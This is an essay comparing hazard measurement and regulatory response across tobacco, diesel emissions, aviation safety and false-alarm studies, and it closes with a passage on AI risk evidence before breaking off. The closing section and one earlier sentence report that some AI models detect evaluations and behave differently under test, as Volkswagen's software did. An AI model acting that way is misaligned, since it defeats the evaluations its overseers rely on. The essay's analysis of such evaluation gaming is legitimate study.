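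These measures removed a false reason to keep smoking but did not make any cigarette less harmful. Other countries did not all drop the figures at the same time. Australia printed them on packs until 2006, according to *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco*.

*The influencing factors of health hazards* describes a stricter machine test, which takes 55-milliliter puffs every 30 seconds with all the ventilation holes blocked. This stops manufacturers from using ventilation to lower the result, but no fixed setting can reproduce how different people smoke different brands. The U.S. Surgeon General considers it more useful to compare the amount of each poison per milligram of nicotine, since smokers adjust their puffing to get nicotine.

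### Diesel cars and three ways to beat a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars also did much better in official tests than in use, but regulators acted far sooner after someone measured the difference. In May 2014 researchers at West Virginia University reported on three diesel cars they had driven on American roads with portable measuring equipment. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned the work and expected the cars to do well. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, although they had passed in the laboratory.

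California's regulators and the EPA investigated, and Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems. In September 2015 it admitted that its software detected the official test from signs such as steering wheel position. The software turned the pollution controls fully on for the test and weakened them in ordinary driving. The EPA issued a notice of violation that month, 16 months after the researchers' report, and in 2016 Volkswagen agreed to a settlement of up to $14.7 billion, which included buying back or repairing cars.

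Differences in the law largely explain why the remedy came faster for car emissions than for cigarettes. Cars sold in the United States had to meet an emissions limit, and using software to hide a failure was illegal, so the road measurements were evidence of an offense. Cigarettes had no legal limit on tar, and a company could drill holes in a filter without breaking the test's rules.

The holes in a ventilated filter dilute the smoke for any person or machine that puffs gently and leaves them uncovered. This lowers the tar and nicotine readings in a machine test, even though the filter does not detect the machine. Changing the test's settings can expose the effect, as researchers did by blocking the holes and taking larger puffs.

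Smokers compensate for a weaker cigarette by drawing harder on it, so the machine test could have misled officials even if every manufacturer had been honest. No inspection of the cigarette would reveal this behavior. Researchers have to measure smokers, as Benowitz did with blood tests.

Volkswagen's software passed the laboratory test by detecting it, a problem that now also arises with some AI models. Repeating the test more carefully would only have produced more good results. The researchers found the difference between laboratory and road results because they measured the cars in ordinary driving, where the software detected no signs of a test.

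## Incident reports in aviation

The official tests of cigarettes and diesel cars misled people partly because they took place outside ordinary use. Aviation gets much of its safety evidence from ordinary flights, including reports by pilots and controllers about near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The main American system for collecting these reports grew out of a near miss in 1974 that too few pilots heard about.

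On December 1, 1974, TWA flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, outside Washington. A controller cleared the crew for the approach, and they took this to mean they could go down to 1,800 feet. That altitude was safe only on a later part of the approach. The Boeing 727 hit a mountain 25 nautical miles from the airport, killing all 92 people on board. An alarm had sounded when the aircraft was 100 feet above the ground, about six seconds before the crash, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

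The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them. In *Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the NTSB identified the crew's decision to descend too soon as the probable cause of the crash. An unclear chart and confusion over what controllers' terms meant contributed to that decision.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had recently started a program that let pilots report safety problems anonymously. The crew reported that the approach was ambiguous, and the airline warned its other pilots. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) mentions only this internal warning, but NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) adds that the FAA, the US aviation regulator,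 also received notice. The FAA had no established way to pass such information quickly to every airline. Six weeks would probably have been long enough to send a bulletin, though perhaps not to redraw the charts.

Within weeks of the crash, the FAA required airliners to carry alarms that warn pilots when they are flying too close to the ground. The NTSB also recommended a national system for reporting incidents. The FAA announced one in the spring of 1975 and agreed that August to have NASA run it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began operating on April 15, 1976.

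### From a report to an alert

Anyone involved in aviation can file a report about their own mistake or someone else's. Most reports come from pilots, but controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and dispatchers also file them.

The FAA pays for the system, but the reports go to NASA because the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licenses. A pilot who has just flown at the wrong altitude has little reason to tell the FAA. NASA cannot punish anyone, and its Ames Research Center in California already had researchers who studied human error.

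NASA's analysts remove anything that could identify the person who filed a report, but keep the relevant details of what happened. According to NASA, they had processed more than 338,000 reports by 1996 without ever breaking confidentiality.

FAA rules bar the agency from using the reports to punish people. If the FAA learns of an accidental violation in another way, a pilot who filed a report within ten days normally escapes a fine or suspension, although the violation can still go on record. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or incompetence. It also does not cover anyone the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years. NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached.

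This arrangement lets some careless pilots off lightly, but the FAA hears about many mistakes that nobody would otherwise have reported, and it can still punish deliberate violations.

Specialists in each branch of aviation read the reports. They warn the relevant organizations about urgent hazards, combine reports of the same event, and add selected reports to a public database.

NASA sends alerts to organizations with the authority to fix the problem. It sent 36 in February 2026, including 13 about airport facilities or procedures. NASA asks the recipients to evaluate the hazard and consider a correction, but it cannot make them act, so any fix depends on their budget, powers and willingness.

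NASA has sent about 8,150 alerts in 50 years, or one for every 280 reports. It sent one for about every 135 reports in the first 20 years, and it has sent one for about every 350 since then. More of the later reports may describe problems that NASA already knew about, or its staff may have less time to follow up each one.

Many reports together can also support a new rule. According to NASA, incident reports contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation and other distractions during critical parts of a flight, such as takeoff and landing. Railroads, health care and firefighting have adopted similar reporting systems, and some people propose one for AI.

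### What the number of reports cannot show

NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, and has received over 2.3 million in total. Those figures do not show how dangerous flying is. Suppose that there are N flights, that a certain kind of event happens on a fraction p of them, and that people report a fraction s of those events. The number of reports, R, is then:

R = N × p × s

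Calculating how often a hazardous event occurs per flight requires the number of flights and the share of events that are reported, as well as the number of reports. Regulators can count flights, but nobody knows what share of events people report voluntarily. If reports double while the number of flights stays the same, the event may have become twice as common, or people may have become twice as likely to report it.

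NASA's monthly totals from 1996 and 2026 show how much the mix of people reporting can change.

| Who filed the reports | March 1996 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots (including air taxi pilots in 2026) | 1,815 | 4,695 |
| Private and other general aviation pilots | 637 | 1,418 |
| Controllers | 83 | 266 |
| Flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers, military and others | 33 | 2,467 |
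| Total | 2,568 | 8,846 |

The last group of reporters accounts for about 39 percent of the increase. In 1996 NASA was trying to persuade more flight attendants and mechanics to take part, and much of the increase in their reports probably reflects this greater willingness to report. The increase among pilots is harder to interpret.

Incident reports are more useful for explaining events than for counting them. A pilot can describe a garbled radio call, a misleading chart or a wrong assumption, any of which might not be obvious from the aircraft's movements.

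Flight recorders and radar capture events whether or not anyone reports them, so analysts can calculate how often they occur. Many airlines routinely check recorder data for signs of trouble. A recorder can show that an aircraft descended too early, but not that the captain misunderstood the controller.

Accident investigators can combine recordings with interviews and wreckage, and can require people to testify, so they can explain a single event much more fully. But they usually begin after people have died, and one crash cannot show how common its causes are on other flights.

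### How much has reporting reduced accidents?

In the 1970s the United States had an air disaster every year or so, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no American passenger airline had a major fatal crash. Nobody can say how much of this improvement came from incident reports, and NASA calls the number of accidents they have prevented "unknowable."

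The effect of incident reporting is hard to isolate because many changes happened together. The TWA crash alone led to calls for better ground alarms, confidential reporting and clearer communication with controllers. The fatal accident rate had also fallen steeply before 1976, as jets replaced piston-engined airliners, so the reporting system cannot have caused that part of the decline.

The effect of incident reports is harder to estimate than the effect of equipment. Engineers can simulate an accident with and without a piece of equipment, but nobody can observe how the last 50 years of aviation would have gone without incident reports.

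Better equipment, training and rules probably prevented most of the accidents directly. Reports helped indirectly, by showing people which improvements to make. NASA gives its reporting system some of the credit for collision alarms and for training crews to work together, although it has an interest in saying so. But crashes alone persuaded the regulator to require ground-proximity alarms, one of the most important improvements, before NASA's system existed.

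### Warnings before the Washington collision

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington when it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

The helicopter was following Route 4, a standard path along the river's east bank that crossed beneath the approach to runway 33. Helicopters were supposed to stay at or below 200 feet. A helicopter at 200 feet directly over the bank would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on a normal descent, according to the NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025). The gap was smaller farther out over the water. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

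The FAA first published the route chart in 1986 in response to an earlier near miss at the same airport. Controllers had cleared a jet and a helicopter for takeoff at about the same time, and their paths conflicted. The NTSB had recommended a chart so that pilots would know the routes.

After the 2025 crash, analysts reviewed data on 944,179 airline takeoffs and landings at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. They found 15,214 occasions, about 13 a day, when an airliner and a helicopter were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. The most serious group in the NTSB's first report was the 85 of these in which the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

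FlightGlobal reported in March 2025 that the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, had said the data came from a voluntary safety reporting system, but the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), explains that the counts came from radar. The radar had recorded the 15,214 encounters, though nobody was routinely adding them up.

Other sources gave very different impressions of the same airspace.

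| Source | Period | Encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary safety reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 close calls | 18 |
| NASA's public database | 1988 to 2024 | 33 close calls | About 1 |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | None | 0 |
| Airliners' flight recorders | 2021 to 2024 | 78 automatic commands to climb or descend | About 20 |
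| Radar, wider limits | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 | About 4,700 |
| Radar, narrower limits | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 | About 26 |

The pilots' reports and the radar count cover different sets of events, so the appearance of 85 in both is a coincidence. The larger count of 15,214 is not a count of near misses either, because in many of those encounters the helicopter crew probably had the jet in sight and was keeping clear of it, as the controller expected. Controllers call this visual separation, and radar cannot show whether it is happening.

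The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter, so it could not easily compare Washington's radar count with those of other airports. In Price (2026), *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, the head of the NTSB's safety data group recalls that estimates made during the investigation conflicted.

The rate of collision-avoidance commands was a misleading measure of safety near Reagan National. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The system does not give these commands to a landing aircraft below 900 feet, and the jets crossed Route 4, the most dangerous place, well below that height. Pilots near the airport received commands on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, but the lower rate did not reflect the danger at that crossing.

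Pilots in the Army brigade that flew these routes filed no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the crash. But radar data from the 13 months before the crash show that 260 of the 523 helicopter flights along the northern part of Route 4 went above the altitude limit at least once. The Army did not know this because it had no program for monitoring its helicopters' flight data.

Personal experience was also a poor guide. One Army instructor had flown Route 4 about 200 times in four years and met an airplane landing on runway 33 fewer than ten times. Each time, the tower told him to wait as he approached the airplane's path. It had "never even crossed his mind" that the route and the landing path might conflict.

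#### A near miss followed from report to fix

The controllers knew about the danger before the crash. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area, and the FAA's database of near collisions recorded the event that May. Controllers in the tower then formed a working group, which proposed moving Route 4 east, over a highway and away from the runway.

Members of the group told investigators they had received little or no explanation for the lack of action. One remembered hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or continuity of government. The NTSB could not obtain any record of the proposal or a reply.

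The group later asked the FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the place where the 2025 collision happened. The FAA refused because its specifications used that term only for places on the ground. It did accept the group's proposed changes to helicopter zone boundaries, which came out of a review of noise complaints.

On March 14, 2025, nearly 12 years after the near miss and about six weeks after the collision, the FAA removed that part of Route 4 from its charts. It has since added cautionary areas to the chart, much as the controllers had asked.

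Controllers in the tower had found the hazard, explained it and proposed a remedy, but nobody with the power to move the route was required to give them a reasoned answer. The FAA was supposed to review the helicopter routes every year but could not produce records of those reviews. Its software for finding risky encounters in radar data flagged 874 around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but reviewers classified none as a near collision. They were looking mainly for broken rules, and flying close to another aircraft under visual separation did not necessarily break one.

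These warnings were less clear at the time than they look in hindsight. Officials had to consider reports from hundreds of airports, and police and government helicopters needed a route through Washington. But the controllers had identified the exact location of the hazard, so the FAA did not need to search millions of flights to find it.

#### The findings and the changes

In January 2026 the NTSB approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations. It found that the FAA had caused the accident by placing the route so close to the runway's approach and failing to review it or act on warnings. It also blamed the air traffic system's heavy reliance on visual separation, especially at such a busy airport.

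People's actions that night also contributed. The helicopter crew said they could see the jet but had probably not identified the right aircraft. One controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes, although there were enough staff to split the work. The Army had not made sure its pilots understood the errors in their altimeters, and the helicopter was above the route's altitude limit.

The FAA has since redesigned other helicopter routes around Washington and audited helicopter charts nationwide. The NTSB also wants the FAA to create a public database of close encounters and to promptly tell operators when their aircraft are involved in one. These steps could help even without new rules. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been setting off airliners' collision alarms.

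Another remedy, requiring aircraft to carry equipment that shows pilots the positions of other aircraft, depends on Congress. Aircraft in busy airspace generally have to broadcast their positions but not to receive those of others. The NTSB told the FAA in 2008 that not requiring the receiving equipment was a mistake. In 2012 Congress ordered the FAA to start work on a requirement for some airspace, but it repealed that order in 2018. In November 2024, less than three months before the collision, the FAA said again that its existing rules were adequate.

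Congressional leaders reached a deal on the ROTOR Act in December 2026. *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the act would require the receiving equipment by 2031. It would cover military and civilian aircraft in crowded airspace, except on high-security missions, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). If Congress passes the bill, the deadline will fall 23 years after the NTSB's 2008 warning.

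The equipment also has to suit the way pilots fly. The helicopter crew had tablets that could have warned them about the jet 48 seconds before the collision. But Army pilots did not usually watch the tablets while flying low, and the alerts did not play through their helmets. The NTSB therefore recommended displays with audible warnings. In its simulations, a newer collision alarm on the jet cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90 percent when adjusted to give commands down to 300 feet.

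### The Boeing 737 MAX risk estimate

In Washington, the FAA had not used its data to estimate the risk. It did estimate the risk of the Boeing 737 MAX after the aircraft's first fatal crash, but let the aircraft keep flying.

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. Another crew had had the same problem in the same aircraft the previous day and landed safely. Indonesian investigators later found that this crew had left important details out of the maintenance log, so people who needed the information did not get it, as with the United near miss in 1974.

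On November 7 the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond if the aircraft's controls kept pushing the nose down. In a risk analysis completed on December 3, the agency estimated that the fault, if left uncorrected, could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, according to FlightGlobal.

The FAA still did not ground the aircraft. Aerospace America reports that Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the crashes, told Congress that the agency had considered the directive sufficient. Boeing was also working on a permanent software change.

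The estimate of 15 crashes covered a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for decades. International Business Times gives the assumed lifespan as 45 years. If each aircraft flew for that long, 15 crashes would mean one for every 14,400 aircraft-years of service. With roughly 350 aircraft in service at the time and the risk spread evenly, the chance of another crash in the next three months would have been under 1 percent. This rough calculation may help explain why it seemed acceptable to wait for new software rather than ground the aircraft at once.

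The weakness of the analysis was its assumption, reported in AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react correctly within 10 seconds. If one crew in 100 failed and every failure caused a crash, the projected 15 crashes would imply 1,500 malfunctions. If one crew in 10 failed, the same malfunctions would cause 150 crashes.

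One of the two Lion Air crews that had faced the malfunction had crashed, which already gave some reason to doubt the assumption. The FAA could reply that neither crew had its new instructions, but those instructions did not explicitly mention MCAS. Critics later faulted both Boeing and the FAA for the omission, according to Flying. A pilot facing several alarms at once would have had to work out what was happening without knowing about the software causing it.

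On March 10, 2019, while the directive was in force, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after takeoff. The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft on March 13, after regulators in many other countries had done so.

The risk analysis became public only that December, when a House committee released it at a hearing, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). Earlier publication would have let pilots and outside engineers challenge the assumption about reaction times while their objections could still affect the decision. The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software to compare readings from two sensors and the agency required new pilot training.

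## What made measurement lead to a remedy

Some of these hazards had a remedy within a year or two of a serious measurement or warning, while leaded gasoline took 49 years. The table compares eleven episodes, fastest first, on seven conditions that might explain the difference.

"Few producers" means only a few organizations had to change what they did. A "fix" can be a substitute, a repair or a new procedure. "Power only" means an organization could have acted, but nothing obliged it to act or to answer the warning. The marks describe the situation during most of the wait for a remedy, except in the last column, which records whether anyone later measured the results.

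| Episode | Years | Independent measurers | Cause shown | Fix ready | Few producers | Harm visible to public | Body with power and duty | Checked afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-proximity alarms, 1974 | Under 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Illegal CFC-11, 2018–2019 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| Volkswagen diesels, 2014–2016 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear |
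| 91 percent cut in lead limit, 1983–1985 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol, 1985–1987 | 2 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| US ban on CFC aerosols, 1974–1978 | 4 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Helicopter Route 4, 2013–2025 | 12 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Power only | Unclear |
| Cigarettes, 1950–1965 | 15 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
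| Feedstock leaks, from 2010 | 16 so far | Yes | Partly | Yes | Unclear | No | Power only | No remedy yet |
| Cigarette tar ratings, 1983–2008 | 25 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Power only | Unclear |
| Leaded gasoline, 1924–1973 | 49 | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |

The fast and slow episodes differ most clearly in whether a body had both the power and the duty to act. Five of the six fast episodes had such a body, and none of the slow ones did. The sixth fast episode was the Montreal Protocol, where governments could act only by agreement, but the Vienna Convention had already given them a procedure for reaching one.

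An agency with no duty to act has reasons to ignore a warning. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, cite an argument that once an agency acknowledges a harm, the public expects it to act and may blame it for not acting sooner. The industry concerned may also accuse it of creating hysteria.

All six fast episodes had independent measurers, but so did the cases of cigarettes, tar ratings and feedstock leaks. Independent measurement may be necessary for a fast remedy, but it is not enough. Having a fix ready may also be necessary, but Route 4 and the tar ratings show that it is not enough either.

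Having few producers made little difference. A few companies are easier to regulate than thousands, but they can also easily organize against regulation, as the lead and tobacco companies did. Visible harm mattered less than one might expect, since four of the six fast remedies dealt with harm the public could not see.

Checking whether a remedy worked can lead to another one. The blood survey, for example, strengthened the case for the 1985 cut in lead. Several of the fast remedies followed earlier ones in this way. Regulators could act quickly on CFC-11, Volkswagen's diesels and the remaining lead because earlier, slower disputes had already produced a treaty, emissions limits and the Clean Air Act.

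Eleven cases are too few to isolate a cause. The episodes are not independent, because four of them concern ozone-depleting chemicals, and anyone who fills in such a table knows how each episode ended. For example, the FAA gets a "Yes" for its duty to act in 1974 and "Power only" for Route 4, largely because it acted in 1974. A stricter judge might give it the same mark both times. Chance is a smaller problem, because six marks placed at random on eleven rows would match the six fast ones exactly only once in 462 tries.

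These conditions do not guarantee a remedy either. The Boeing 737 MAX had a single manufacturer, a widely known crash and a regulator with the power to ground it, but it kept flying after the FAA estimated the risk, until a second crash. It is not in the table because that crash, rather than the estimate, led to the grounding.

### Three theories of when governments act

In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He calls such disasters focusing events. According to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, these are sudden, rare and harmful events that can reveal a policy failure, mobilize people and open a "window of opportunity" for change. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, for example, ended 14 years of deadlock in Congress over laws on cleaning up spills.

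Birkland's theory predicts that governments will act soon after a disaster and neglect harms that build up slowly. The theory fits aviation well, since the FAA required ground-proximity alarms and moved Route 4 only after fatal crashes. It also helps explain why governments did so little early on to regulate cigarettes, which kill people one at a time over decades.

No disaster preceded the aerosol ban, the 1985 lead cut, or the action on CFC-11 and Volkswagen, and the lead workers' deaths in 1924 did not produce a lasting national remedy. Birkland, who does not claim that every disaster changes policy, writes that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results than the *Exxon Valdez* spill because its effects were intangible and people were already deeply divided over nuclear power.

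AI Impacts' list of warning signs also suggests that the response to an event depends on much more than the harm it does. AI Impacts rates the harm from Three Mile Island as too small to measure, but notes that no new American nuclear plant began construction for decades afterward. It links mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep to a sharp rise in European opposition to genetically modified organisms in the late 1990s, although it rates both events as having little relevance to such organisms.

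AI Impacts warns that it did not read some of its sources thoroughly or check that they were representative, and it is less confident about the examples that did not come from its own case studies. For example, a reader who looked only at the order of events would overestimate the effect of the Three Mile Island accident. Hansen and Tickner note that by late 1975, more than three years before the accident, American utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors and canceled nine, mainly for financial reasons. AI Impacts does mention the earlier cancellations. Its list also consists mostly of events that were followed by policy changes, so it cannot be used to estimate how often warning signs lead to policy changes.

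Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) cites John Kingdon's work in asking why governments take up some issues and adopt some proposals but not others. In Kingdon's theory, policy changes when officials recognize a problem, a workable solution exists and the politics are favorable, all at the same time. Measuring a hazard meets only the first of these conditions.

This fits the aerosol ban, which came when there was a new theory of ozone loss, substitutes were cheap, and the public was worried about pollution. It also fits lead in the early 1970s, when catalytic converters were about to make unleaded gasoline necessary anyway. The problem with cigarettes was clear by the mid-1950s, but smokers had no harmless substitute and governments were reluctant to face opposition.

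Kingdon's theory fits most of the episodes, partly because it is flexible. After a law has passed, one can nearly always say that the politics must have been favorable. The 1985 lead cut is a harder test, because the EPA made it under an administration that had considered relaxing the limits. If the evidence on costs and benefits changed the politics, the theory still fits, but it would not have predicted the cut.

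David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that people cannot know enough about a technology's harms while it is new and easy to change. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his view that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow."

Leaded gasoline is a good example of Collingridge's dilemma. In 1925, two years after it went on sale, a ban would have been fairly cheap, but nobody could yet show that the exhaust harmed the public. By the time Patterson and Needleman had better evidence, refineries and car engines had depended on lead for decades. Collingridge knew this history. The domination of a research field by a few experts became known as the "Kehoe problem."

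CFCs fit this pattern less well. They had been in use for decades by 1974, but the United States banned most aerosol uses within four years. How much people depend on a technology can vary greatly between its uses.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, tests the dilemma against about 40 years of cases and concludes that it is real but often manageable. Regulators have done fairly well with new technologies that cause harm in familiar ways, such as by emitting a known pollutant. They have been slower when scientists discover that a technology, even an old one, causes harm in a previously unknown way. The article gives CFCs as an example. It also puts substances found to be harmful at doses once thought safe in this category, and lead fits that description.

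According to the article, aviation is a success despite the difficulty of predicting accidents, because a limited number of competent organizations run similar aircraft and hardly anyone opposes strict safety. The Washington collision fits this explanation poorly, since the controllers' proposal made no progress for 12 years even though everyone involved favored safety.

### What the choice of cases hides

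A more basic problem is that all the hazards in the table were real, and nearly all eventually had a remedy. Looking only at warnings that proved correct makes every delay look like a mistake and every doubter look foolish or dishonest. To judge how much weight a new warning deserves, readers also need to know about false alarms.

The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the concluding analysis of its 2001 case studies, covers a wider range of hazards, including asbestos, overfishing and hormones. It found that effective action often came years or decades after a problem was identified, and sometimes more than a century after. In many cases adequate information existed well before governments took decisive action, but the right people either did not get it in time or discounted it.

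Mad cow disease is one of the agency's clearest examples of false reassurance. British scientists identified the disease in 1986, and the government maintained that cows did not pass it to their calves. Research to check this began only in 1989, and eventually showed that cows did pass it on. Nobody ever surveyed how many infected cattle without symptoms were entering the food supply, yet throughout this period the government cited a lack of evidence to reassure people.

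These cases confirm that people are often slow to act on correct warnings, but they cannot show how often warnings are correct. In every case in the 2001 volume, people had failed to act on a genuine early warning. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable.

### The study of 88 alleged false alarms

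In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) looked for regulatory false alarms. They searched books, articles and websites, interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as overregulation. A few critics of regulation supplied most of them.

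To count as a regulatory false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. Authorities must have taken regulatory measures against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence," defined as 67 percent or more, that the risk did not exist. To judge the evidence, the researchers relied on international scientific reviews where they could, then on national reviews, and then on journal articles. Hansen and Tickner give the classification of every case, from which these totals come:

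| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumors |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Two of the hazards in these histories, ozone depletion and lung cancer from second-hand smoke, are among the 28 real risks that critics had dismissed as false alarms. Besides saccharin, the actual false alarms were an American vaccination campaign against swine flu, the slow approval of food irradiation, and a government decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. Only saccharin and irradiation involved a suspected hazard from a technology.

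Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that the researchers labeled many risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, they treated the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the risks from dioxin were real. They also treated deliberately cautious regulatory estimates as true values. Cox argued that such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why the study found so few false alarms.

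The Scientific Alliance, a group critical of precautionary regulation, complained on the Cambridge Network's website that the definition excludes scares that don't lead to regulation. Its example was the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, which led some British parents not to vaccinate their children. It also called the confidence threshold subjective. Hansen and Tickner accept that the classification is partly subjective and that other researchers might reach different totals.

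The threshold also makes false alarms hard to confirm, because showing that something is harmless takes much more evidence than raising a doubt. Hansen and Tickner note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. If a quarter of the 32 uncertain cases had led to regulation and turned out to be harmless, false alarms would triple from 4 to 12.

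Another study found a much higher share of mistaken warnings. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, who examined 31 American controversies over health risks from 1948 to 1971, taken from an earlier researcher's list. Mazur judged 13 of the warnings (42 percent) mistaken and 18 valid. He assessed whether each warning was true, not whether the government had regulated needlessly, so both studies could be right if most false alarms fade before they lead to regulation.

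Mazur also found that people at the time could have used a warning's source to help judge it. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution were more often valid than those from a government official or a campaign group. The amount of news coverage was unrelated to whether a warning was valid. The main warnings about CFCs, smoking and lead all came from ordinary research at such institutions, but they support the finding less strongly because these cases were chosen from hazards that proved real.

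Neither study can show what share of all regulations is unnecessary, because neither started from a sample of regulations. Hansen and Tickner conclude that "fear of false positives is misplaced," which goes further than their evidence. They have shown that critics of regulation often chose poor examples, but not that acting on weak evidence costs little.

### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

The best-documented overreaction among the 88 cases involved a disease rather than a technology, but officials faced the same choice between acting early and waiting for better evidence. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the virus that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. In March, President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

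The evidence for vaccinating everyone was weaker than it looked. Every known new strain of flu had caused a major epidemic, but scientists might never have noticed earlier strains that died out quickly. The experts had the same selection problem as a historian who studies only warnings that came true.

One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The committee never properly discussed the idea, though some members reportedly thought distributing the vaccine would take too long. Two later studies suggested the virus was mild. In one, British researchers gave it to six volunteers, and four developed only minor symptoms.

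The epidemic never came. The program had vaccinated about 40 million Americans when officials suspended it in December, after reports linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By then, 107 cases had been reported, including six deaths. About one vaccinated person in 100,000 to 200,000 developed the disease, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Federal, state and local agencies spent over $120 million on the program, and the more than 4,100 lawsuits that followed probably cost the government another $100 million.

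The decision was still easier to defend than its result suggests. The flu pandemic of 1968 had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the country $3.9 billion. Counting only money, a program costing about $225 million was worthwhile if it had at least roughly a 6 percent chance of preventing a similar pandemic. The more serious mistake was to treat making the vaccine and giving it to everyone as a single decision. Storing the vaccine first would also have been risky, but officials would have had time to learn from the studies before exposing 40 million people to the risk of side effects.

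Hansen and Tickner argue that the harm from false alarms may not last as long as the harm from missed hazards, because people can quickly notice overregulation. That was true of swine flu, but not of food irradiation. In 1968 American regulators withdrew their approval for irradiating canned bacon after a review found harmful effects in animals, and they did not approve irradiation of spices until 1983. One estimate put the cost of food-borne disease in the country at up to $5.3 billion a year. Better hygiene might have prevented many of the same illnesses, so nobody knows how much of that cost irradiation would have saved. The people who fell ill could not have known that the delay might be responsible.

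## AI risk demonstrations and evaluations

Officials deciding what to do about AI can act early on weak evidence or wait for better evidence, the same choice officials faced with swine flu in 1976. Most of the evidence about AI resembles a kind used in the earlier cases, but none of it matches exactly.

| AI evidence | Nearest historical kind | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Standard evaluations, which give every model the same tasks | The cigarette smoking machine | A cigarette could not recognize the machine |
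| Forecasts of future systems | Models of ozone loss | Laboratories could measure the reaction rates in ozone models, but AI progress has no such constants |
| Developers' reports on their own models | Research paid for by lead and tobacco companies | An AI company can gain from seeming to have a powerful product, even a dangerous one |
| Model organisms, which researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous trait | Animal experiments | The researchers put the trait there themselves |

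### Standard evaluations and the smoking machine

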